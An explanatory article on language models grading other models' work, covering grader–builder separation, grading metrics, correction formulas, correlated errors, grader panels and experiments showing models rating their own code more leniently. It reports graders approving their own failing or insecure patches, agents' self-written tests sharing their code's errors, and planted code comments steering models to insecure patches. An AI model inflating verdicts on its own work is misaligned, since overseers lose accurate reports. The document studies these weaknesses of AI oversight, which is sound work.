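# Language models as graders: separating the grader from the builder, and the biases that remain

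## What a model grader does, and the ways to separate it from the builder

A model grader is a language model that scores a piece of work, ranks it, or marks it pass or fail. Very often, the work was also produced by a language model, called the builder. Developers use model graders because human readers are slow and expensive, and because an essay or a chat reply has no answer key for a program to check against. The most convenient grader is the builder itself, because it already has the finished work (the artifact) in its context.

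In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for a JavaScript function that finds the one element appearing only once in a sorted array. The function was wrong because it used a plain binary search that didn't account for repeated elements. When the researchers gave the code back to the same model and asked whether it correctly implemented the description, yes or no, the model answered yes. It got 443 of 966 JavaScript problems wrong, and it approved 412 of those 443 programs. In everyday use, people ask this question in the same chat, right after the model writes the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) reproduced that arrangement in *Self-Attribution Bias* with the follow-up "Now rate the correctness of the above patch", where a patch is a proposed change to existing code.

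Current coding agents (models that edit and run code on their own) write far better programs than GPT-3.5 did, but they still seldom notice their own mistakes. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents extended a software feature over several stages in one unbroken session, without being told whether the earlier stages had worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

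### Forms of grading, and where the grades go

The practice in its present form dates from 2023. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 85% of the comparisons where both named a winner, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. The paper also named position bias, verbosity bias and a possible bias towards the grader's own answers, though its data were not enough to determine whether the last one exists. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) included GPT-4's grades alongside human votes in a public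 ranking of chatbots. Other groups trained models specifically to grade; *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J, all from 2023.

The 85% measures agreement with human taste, which is different from correctness. On ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers on the page had misled it. When Zheng and colleagues told it to work out the problem before grading, the failures fell to 6, and it sometimes copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. When they had it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then gave it its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. Twenty trials is a small sample, but this is an early case of a grader improving because it did part of its work without seeing what it was grading.

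Graders return their verdicts in several forms. Choosing between two answers picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten models give 45 pairs for each question, and a hundred give 4,950. Scoring each answer separately avoids these comparisons, but the scores are coarser and may drift when the developer replaces the grading model. A grader can also pass or fail the artifact on each criterion in a written list, called a rubric. A reviewer lists faults, usually with a location and a severity for each. Some of these forms can be converted into others, since two scores imply a preference and a rule such as "no critical faults" turns a list of faults into a pass or fail.

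Benchmarks were the first large use of model graders. Developers also use them in training, where they reward a model for answers that a grader prefers, so the grader's mistakes affect the next model. Many of these training graders are reward models, which, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, score each response separately, so that responses are compared by their scores. In software work, agents review their own proposed changes before anyone merges them. Graders are also used inside agent loops. *Define outcomes*, a manual page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a grader that checks an agent's artifact against a rubric and sends back the criteria it failed to meet. The agent then tries again.

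### What a grader can share with a builder

A turn is one uninterrupted response. A session is a whole conversation, and the model reads all of it, or as much as fits, each time it writes a response. A grader in the builder's session therefore reads the production history, including the drafts, the visible reasoning and the excuses for a shortcut. A developer can pass the request to a grader in another session without that history, but any ambiguity in the request will still be there.

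A new session of the same model starts a new conversation but keeps the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so the grader will often have the same gaps in knowledge as the builder. Models in the same family come from one developer and usually have related training. Even rival developers train on overlapping public text. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) sorts independence into context, timing, role and model, and warns that a different developer does not guarantee different training data.

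These shared elements give an order of separations, from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What the grader reads besides the artifact | What it still shares with the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | The request and the builder's work so far | Everything |
| Later turn, same session | The request and the conversation | Everything except the turn |
| New session with the request | The request | Request, weights, family, training data |
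| New session, artifact alone | Nothing | Weights, family, training data |
| Different model | The request, or nothing | Much training data, sometimes the family |
| Check without a model | Nothing | Nothing, if the builder did not write the check |

For the same-turn arrangement, Khullar and colleagues told the model to write a patch and rate it in one response. In a later turn, the patch appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier message. In a new session, it appears in the user's message, with nothing in the layout to mark it as the model's work. Developers have reasons to prefer the arrangements near the top of the table. A follow-up question is easy to build, and the system can save money by reusing its earlier computation on the conversation.

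The table orders arrangements by how much the grader shares with the builder, and a grader lower in the table does not necessarily grade better. A reviewer that hasn't seen the request cannot tell whether a working program is the one somebody wanted, and a different model may be a weaker one. The table also combines the choice of what the grader reads with the choice of which model grades. A developer can give a second model the entire conversation, so that the grader has different weights but still sees how the work was produced.

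The test suite, in the last row, needs the most care. It runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. No model takes part in the verdict, but someone has to decide what the expected results are. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 runs in which an agent tested its own engineering code, submitted it and failed an independent check. In 71 of them (28.5%), the tests and the code contained the same error or unchecked assumption. One agent, built on the model Kimi K3, misread a material parameter in a calculation of how metal hardens, and used the wrong value in both the program and the expected results. The program passed the agent's tests but failed four of the five outside checks. The 28.5% covers only failed runs, so it is not the overall rate at which self-written tests mislead.

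In a study by Wang and colleagues, agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own last tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so an agent's own passing tests gave almost no information about whether its work would pass the hidden ones. Writing more tests may not help if they all check the same thing. *VerifierBench* (2026) uses the term "confirmatory self-testing" for the habit of testing a checking program only on solutions it already accepts, and found it in eight of 16 faulty checking programs.

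Tests that the agent did not write can also miss failures. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts 184 failed attempts in which a coding agent's last tests passed and it claimed success. In 93 of them, the tests that passed were the project's existing suite. The outside checks that researchers treat as known answers can also be wrong. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in a test-based verifier, of which 24 caused it to reject sound work and two caused it to accept bad work.

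A developer can also have another model write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra as coder with Claude Fable 5.1 as tester. The tester could read the task description and run the compiled program, but it could not see the source code or the coder's conversation. They estimate that this pair would solve a task in all three of three attempts 88.8% of the time, against 68.8% and 79.4% for the two models working alone. The solo figures come from single responses written without running code, so the gain reflects execution, revision and a larger budget as well as the second model.

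### Human precedents

People separated makers from checkers long before language models. Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection at IBM in the 1970s, in which a few colleagues go through a program together under a moderator, and the programmer attends but doesn't run the meeting. Blind peer review hides the author's name from the reviewer, although the two may well have learned from the same textbooks. A financial auditor must have no stake in the company and gets part of the evidence from outside it, for example by asking the bank directly for balances. Song attributes the value of peer review, double-blind evaluation and audit to a verifier free of the biases that shaped the work. The comparison with people fails for self-review, because a person cannot forget having written a report, whereas a model reviewing its own work in a new session has no trace of the old one, unless the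 developer has given it a memory that persists between sessions, as Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes.

### Measuring a grader

To evaluate a grader, researchers need correct labels obtained without it. Suppose a grader passes or fails 100 functions, and reliable tests show that 40 are wrong.

| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | 24 | 16 | 40 |
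| Correct function | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong functions that the grader catches, 24 of 40, or 60%. The false pass rate is the rest of that row, 16 of 40, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct functions that it fails, 6 of 60, or 10%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are justified, 24 of 30, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are:

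F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.69

Precision depends on how much of the work is wrong as well as on the grader. If only 10 of the 100 functions were wrong and the grader's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 6 and reject 9 correct ones, for a precision of 40%. For a reviewer that lists faults, the same formulas apply to individual faults instead of whole functions, so recall is the share of all real faults that the reviewer lists.

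Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide large changes in how a grader errs. When Yu and colleagues reversed their question, telling the model that the code was wrong and asking whether it agreed, recall on the JavaScript problems rose from 7% to 47% and the false rejection rate from 1% to 32%, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 59%. The meaning of "false positive" also differs between papers. Yu and colleagues use it for a correct program that the model called buggy, while *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* uses it for bad work that the verifier accepted.

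When a grader gives scores, the number of correct and wrong items that pass depends on where the developer sets the pass mark. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the pass mark. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two correct functions score 9 and 7 and two wrong ones score 8 and 3, the correct function scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct item scores higher than every wrong one. A grader with a high AUROC can still be lenient, because adding two points to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can let more wrong work pass at a fixed pass mark.

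Leniency of that sort is a bias, so unlike random error, it doesn't average out over repeated runs. If a grader gives the same essay 6, then 8, then 7, the variation is random, and averaging more runs will produce a stable score. But if it adds a point whenever the essay is presented as its own work, the average will stay a point too high however many runs it includes.

Telling a bias from a deserved grade is harder. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story ingredients and then score all the sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and everyone else's 3.79. Nearly every other grader also placed Kimi's sets among the best, so this gap alone doesn't show favouritism. The researchers therefore estimated how strict each grader is overall and how well each builder's sets do with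 all graders, and counted as self-preference only the part of a model's scores for its own sets that these two estimates didn't explain. Since the task has no known answers, "quality" here means whatever the ten graders agree on, and a bias common to all ten would count as quality.

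## Theory: what a passing grade is worth when grader and builder share errors

Recall and the false rejection rate describe how a grader treats work whose quality researchers already know. A developer who has only a passing grade needs one more calculation to estimate the quality of the work.

### The chance that passed work is correct

Suppose a builder gets 20% of its programs wrong, and a grader falsely rejects 10% of the correct programs and catches 70% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 800 are correct, and the grader passes 720 of them. It also passes 60 of the 200 wrong ones. So 720 of the 780 passed programs are correct, or 92.3%, compared with 80% before grading. If w is the share of work that is wrong, then

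share of passed work that is correct = (1 − w) × true pass rate / [(1 − w) × true pass rate + w × false pass rate]

where the true pass rate is the share of correct work that the grader passes, here 90%.

If the grader instead misses some of the same errors as the builder, it might catch only 30% of the wrong programs. It still passes 720 correct programs, but it also passes 140 wrong ones, so the correct share drops to 720 of 860, or 83.7%. That is less than four percentage points better than with no grading, and the developer has lost 80 correct programs to false rejections.

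Recall can fall this far even if the grader is decent in general. Suppose it catches 70% of the builder's errors that it would not have made itself, and none of those it would have made. If it would have made four in seven of the builder's errors, its recall is 30%. Recall measured on another model's errors, or on errors that researchers planted, can therefore greatly overstate the share of errors a grader catches in its own model's work.

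Before grading, the odds that a program is correct are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by the true pass rate divided by the false pass rate, which is 0.9/0.3 = 3 in the first case, giving 12 to 1. If a second grader has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first grader's, its pass triples the odds again, to 36 to 1, so 97.3% of the programs that pass both are correct. Requiring both passes also rejects 19% of correct programs. A second grader that always returns the first one's verdict leaves the odds at 12 to 1, however accurate it is when tested alone.

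Real pairs of graders fall between these two cases. If each grader misses a share m of the wrong programs, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is m² + ρ × m(1 − m). With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, both miss 17.4% of the wrong programs, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. If false rejections correlate to the same degree, work that passes both graders is 95.1% correct, so the second grader brings a little more than half the improvement that an independent one would.

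### How a grader ranks two equal models

The false pass rate so far was a single number, but it may depend on who built the work. Take two models that are both right 70% of the time, and a grader that passes 95% of correct answers from either. It passes 40% of its own model's wrong answers and 20% of the other model's. The observed pass rates are

own model: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 78.5%

other model: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 72.5%

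The six-point gap is the share of wrong answers times the difference in false pass rates, 0.3 × 0.2. Adding questions narrows the error bars but doesn't remove the gap. To get the same score, the other model would have to be right 78% of the time. The gap shrinks as models improve, to one point when both are right 95% of the time, but the real differences between leading models tend to shrink too. The false pass rates of 40% and 20% are invented for this example, and measured values appear later with the experiments on self-preference.

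### Correcting a pass rate

Each observed rate is a mixture:

observed rate = accuracy × true pass rate + (1 − accuracy) × false pass rate

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (observed rate − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where a test also misses some cases and flags some healthy people. In the example, it recovers the true rate for both models: (78.5 − 40)/(95 − 40) = 70% and (72.5 − 20)/(95 − 20) = 70%.

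*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for model graders. It estimates the two pass rates from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled and the model has graded. The paper also works out when the uncorrected rate is too high and when it is too low. A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones overstates the accuracy of any model below 75% and understates that of any model above it. This makes models look closer in accuracy than they are, even when the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. The paper simulated such a grader with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while the interval around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

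The correction breaks down when its denominator, the difference between the true and false pass rates (known as Youden's J), is small. At J = 0 the grader passes correct and wrong work equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which is which. Just above zero, small errors in the estimated rates change the result greatly. Having too few labels also makes the result unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples to estimate one of the two rates on the film dataset MovieLens, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

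The formula also works for the share of defective work, using the grader's recall and false alarm rate. If the grader flags nothing, the formula can't correct for the defects it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case in a batch of conversations from transaction agents in commercial use: the grader reported no defects, human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was zero or less. Researchers sometimes set negative estimates to zero, which puts them in the valid range but adds no information about the true share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that flags 3.2% of dissimilar pairs of review comments as similar.

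Borrowed error rates are a more serious problem for comparisons. Suppose the developer in the example above doesn't know that the false pass rate depends on the builder, and uses the average of 30% for both models. The corrected accuracies are then 74.6% and 65.4%, so the correction has widened the false gap from 6 points to 9.2.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same thing with real models. The builders, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma's. It also passed more than 60% of the wrong answers from both.

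| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw grades put it well behind Qwen. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models widened Qwen's false lead to about 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using each model's own error rates removed this confident error, but J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09, and the interval for its accuracy ran from 0 to 100%. Fiedler also tried Gemma 4 31B as the grader, and it still marked Gemma 3 below Qwen despite being from the same family as Gemma 3. Error rates that depend on the builder therefore do not necessarily favour a model from the grader's family.

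Lee and colleagues do point out that the correction still holds if the calibration set contains more correct work than the test set, because this leaves the two pass rates unchanged. The correction requires the grader to pass correct work at the same rate whatever its source, and likewise for wrong work. A grader that favours its own model violates this condition, and the remedy is to label some work from every model in the comparison. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) goes further and lets the grader's error rates vary between regions of the output space.

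Researchers can get the rates more easily when they control the errors. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, used model graders to decide whether a review had reported a particular defect. To calibrate them, Farrag inserted findings that did report a defect and added sham defects. The graders recognised 3,362 of 3,384 inserted findings and credited 26 of 2,256 shams. Because these rates were nearly perfect, correcting for the graders' errors changed one large difference between reviewers only from 32.4 to 32.6 points. The correction still assumes that the graders handle real findings as well as they handle inserted ones.

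Even a good correction fixes only the average pass rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These largely offset each other, leaving the overall rate off by four points, but all 24 verdicts were still wrong. A corrected pass rate therefore doesn't help a developer decide whether to merge a particular program.

### How often models make the same mistakes

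Software engineers measured shared errors long before there were model graders. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output. This works well if the versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. They ran the programs on a million random inputs, and two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them, far more than expected if the failures were independent.

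Some of this overlap would occur even without common training or copied ideas, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all errors are subtle and half are obvious, and each of two unrelated graders misses 50% of the subtle ones and 10% of the obvious ones. Each grader then misses 30% of all errors. Both miss the same error (0.5² + 0.1²)/2 = 13% of the time, compared with 9% if their misses were independent across all errors.

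The largest measurement for language models comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which uses multiple-choice answers from 71 models on HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard, and 349 on the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

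Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. After controlling for those factors, pairs in which both models were accurate also agreed more often. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on over 99.8% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

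If the grader marks answers by comparing them with its own, these figures can be converted into a false pass rate, because it passes a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Suppose the grader also gets half of the builder's failed questions wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the false pass rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If they agreed only by chance, it would be about 17%. Kim and colleagues graded the HELM data this way, using each company's most accurate model as the answer key. Each of these models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it was wrong itself.

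Most graders read an answer and judge it, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested that arrangement. Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models give the same answer, then removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, which shouldn't count as thinking alike. The measure is

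similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Nine graders without an answer key then marked free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions. Each grader gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the graded model, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader.

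In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If those accuracies carried over to the free-text answers, the grader must have passed at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's, even if it passed every correct one. Those rates would be higher than the invented 40% and 20% in the ranking example. The study is correlational, though. Proving that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues regard as an open problem.

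They also compared 130 models from different developers and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, but there is little sign that the problem has gone away. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark from October, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

There are two reasons to be careful with such numbers. The first is that a few "shared errors" are faults in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong, and in six the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such cases are rare, since all 37 models failed 160 questions in that benchmark. The second and larger reason is that a multiple-choice question offers only a few attractive wrong answers, while a program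 can go wrong in any number of places. Song's comparison of reviewers suggests that their lists of faults overlap less than multiple-choice errors do, with 52.2% overlap within one model and 37–46% across models.

### How far model grades can replace human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved an upper limit on how many human labels a grader can save when developers need such labels to correct it. The limit is low in the case that matters most, when the new model is at least as good as its grader.

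They first show why labels are necessary. On yes/no questions, a grader that marks by its own answers gives the best model the lowest mark if all the models are right wherever the grader is right, because every further correct answer disagrees with the grader. Even a grader with high overall agreement with people can rank models wrongly. If it agrees with the true labels on a share r of the answers, its estimate of a model's accuracy can be off by 1 − r in either direction, so two models must differ by more than 2(1 − r) before their order is certain. At 85% agreement, the figure that made GPT-4 popular as a grader in 2023, they must differ by more than 30 percentage points.

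Prediction-powered inference can remove this bias with a small human-labelled sample. The developer averages the grader's scores over a large sample of answers, then adds the average difference between human and grader scores on the labelled part. If the grader passes 78.5% of all answers, and people score the labelled ones 8.5 points lower than the grader does, the estimate is 70%. The labelled answers must come from the model under evaluation, so this method avoids the borrowed error rates that made the Rogan–Gladen correction inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a refined version correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but estimated the gap at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

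Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using the same random samples can beat the refined version. Let ρ be the correlation between human labels and model grades. Unlimited model grades can then make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. For the two equal models in the ranking example, this factor is 1.60 when the grader marks its own model and 2.45 when it marks the other. To match the precision of 1,000 human labels, the developer needs about 624 labels in the first case and 408 in the second. So favouritism costs labels even after the developer has corrected for it.

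The main theorem is that if a grader agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. For example, when the model is right 90% of the time, a grader that passes everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time and contributes nothing. A grader that passes 95% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones also agrees 90% of the time, and its factor is only 1.21. This is because, when errors are rare, a grader can reach high agreement mostly by passing correct answers, but the value of its grades depends heavily on catching the few wrong ones.

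On the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and on MMLU it was often far below. Letting the grader report a probability instead of a pass or fail raised the factor somewhat. The limit rises as the grader gets better than the builder. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the builder, the limit for this method is 4.

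The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. But checking a proof or running a program against a specification may be much easier than writing the proof or program. When it is, a grader can be far more accurate than the builder, even with the same weights. The theorem also assumes that the developer picks answers to label at random. Choosing them more cleverly can save somewhat more labels, though in Dorner and colleagues' tests of one such method, the savings at the frontier rarely exceeded a factor of two.

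Lee and colleagues similarly examined when the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses human labels to calibrate a grader, does worse than simply averaging those labels. If the grader's error rates are equal on correct and wrong work, their formula requires it to be right at least 85% of the time for calibration to be the better choice. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they tested met this threshold, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for graders, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

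### Panels of graders

Taking a majority vote among several graders may reduce these errors. If nine graders are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large grader across six datasets.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The known answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k graders have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth

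k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine graders were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding graders with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for its best member. A panel of independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by up to 6.5 points. Kohli considers this compatible with the earlier result because Verga and colleagues compared panels with an average grader. A panel still protects a developer who doesn't know which grader is best, and finding out requires labels.

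When Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall. Choosing graders from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, other pairs averaged 0.39, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting votes by accuracy, or by error rates inferred from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap. Part of the apparent error may be a convention that the models share and the human annotators don't, since the models as a group called sentences contradictory too often. But the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

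*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports the same pattern among models that answer questions rather than grade answers. A majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

A panel can still sort cases by how likely its verdict is to be right. Kohli's nine graders were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. When any of them disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A developer could sensibly send those disagreements to a person, but this would miss the 29 items on which all nine graders gave the same wrong answer.

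## Experiments on apparent authorship: the same work graded as one's own and as another's

A grader with the same gaps in knowledge as the builder will miss some errors however a developer presents the work. The presentation may cause it to miss more. A simple experiment can isolate this effect by keeping the work identical and changing only its apparent author. If the grade changes, the cause can't be the quality or style of the work.

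Researchers change a text's apparent author through the layout of the conversation or through a label. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as the user's or its own, so an experimenter can change the layout by putting the same text in either kind of message. With a label, the text stays in the user's message and a sentence beside it names the author. Layout has had large effects in experiments so far, but researchers disagree about whether labels matter.

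### Rating a patch inside and outside the conversation

Khullar and colleagues used this layout. They took problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in open-source software, and kept those that an older model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to fix. Newer models then wrote patches, and each project's tests determined which patches worked. The paper counts ten models but lists eleven, of which the newest are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model rated the correctness of its patches out of 10 in the same response as the patch, in the next turn and in a new session.

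The ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the new session, 0.92 in the next turn, and 0.89 in the same response. So when comparing a working patch with a failing one, the grader ranked them the wrong way round about 1% of the time in the new session and 11% in the same response. These figures describe a single grader, but it is unclear which one, because the paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 while the caption of the matching plot describes GPT-5 rating its own code. The bias appeared in every model, though not in every task.

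The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose most, while those of working patches changed less. The scale's upper limit may contribute, because a patch already rated 9 can't gain much. If a developer uses a fixed pass mark, more failing patches will pass. In a related test, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches, and in one setting the graders were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as their own work.

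The bias appeared only when the grader had really written the patch and the patch was presented as its own earlier message. The same model rated the same patches accurately in a new session, so shared gaps in knowledge can't explain these results. The layout alone can't explain them either, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patches where the grader's own earlier message would be. They therefore suspect that the model in some way recognises its own output.

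This makes the bias easy to miss. Developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Such a test would have shown an AUROC of 0.99 for an arrangement that achieves 0.92 in use, and a pass mark chosen on those examples would let through more of the grader's own failing patches than expected. Fixed examples can even suggest the opposite bias. When ten models graded essays about ethical questions, none of which they had written, seven were harsher on average when an essay was presented as their own, by 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B.

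Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like one the model would have produced itself.

A smaller experiment used multiple-choice questions, including 1,000 with no right answer, so that knowledge couldn't justify a preference. Models rated every option, chose one, then rated them all again. The chosen option's rating rose, but this effect was weaker and less consistent across models than the effect on code.

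All of these tasks were short. Khullar and colleagues didn't examine long agent sessions, where the patch may be many turns back or appear only as a summary.

### Errors that models correct only in the user's message

A model may also leave an error in its own answer that it would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error in two places. In one version the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies that this is wrong. In the other version, the user asks the question and the model's own response already begins with "The answer is 3", after which the model may continue. It often just stops. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

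blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own response / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The value is 0 if the model recovers equally often in both cases and 1 if it never recovers from the error in its own response. For Claude Sonnet 4 on very easy questions, the two accuracies were 42.7% and 99.7%, for a blind spot of 57%. Across 14 models that don't reason before answering, the average over three problem sets was 64.5%. Their accuracies were:

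| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own response | Own response, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, inserted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, real model errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the very easy questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from its own error 97.6% of the time, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning switched off, did so 0.4% of the time.

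As the last column shows, adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. So the models had the knowledge to fix the error but didn't use it. Tsui traces this failure to training data. In ordinary training sets, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction, while the typical example in two large sets of reasoning data contains 30 to 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

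Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models on the two versions. Subtracting the average activity at the end of the error in one version from that in the other gives a direction that represents whose message contains the error. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activity along this direction, towards its state when reading a user's message, raised its recovery rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

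The experiment differs from grading because nobody asks the model to check anything. A wrong answer in the user's message calls for a reply, while the same answer in the model's own response looks like finished work. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate whose message it is from where it comes in the conversation, and so makes no claim about authorship. Explicitly asking for a grade might reduce the blind spot, as "Wait" does.

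Inserted errors also make the problem look more fixable than it is. Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of the remaining errors must be ones the models couldn't have corrected wherever they were presented.

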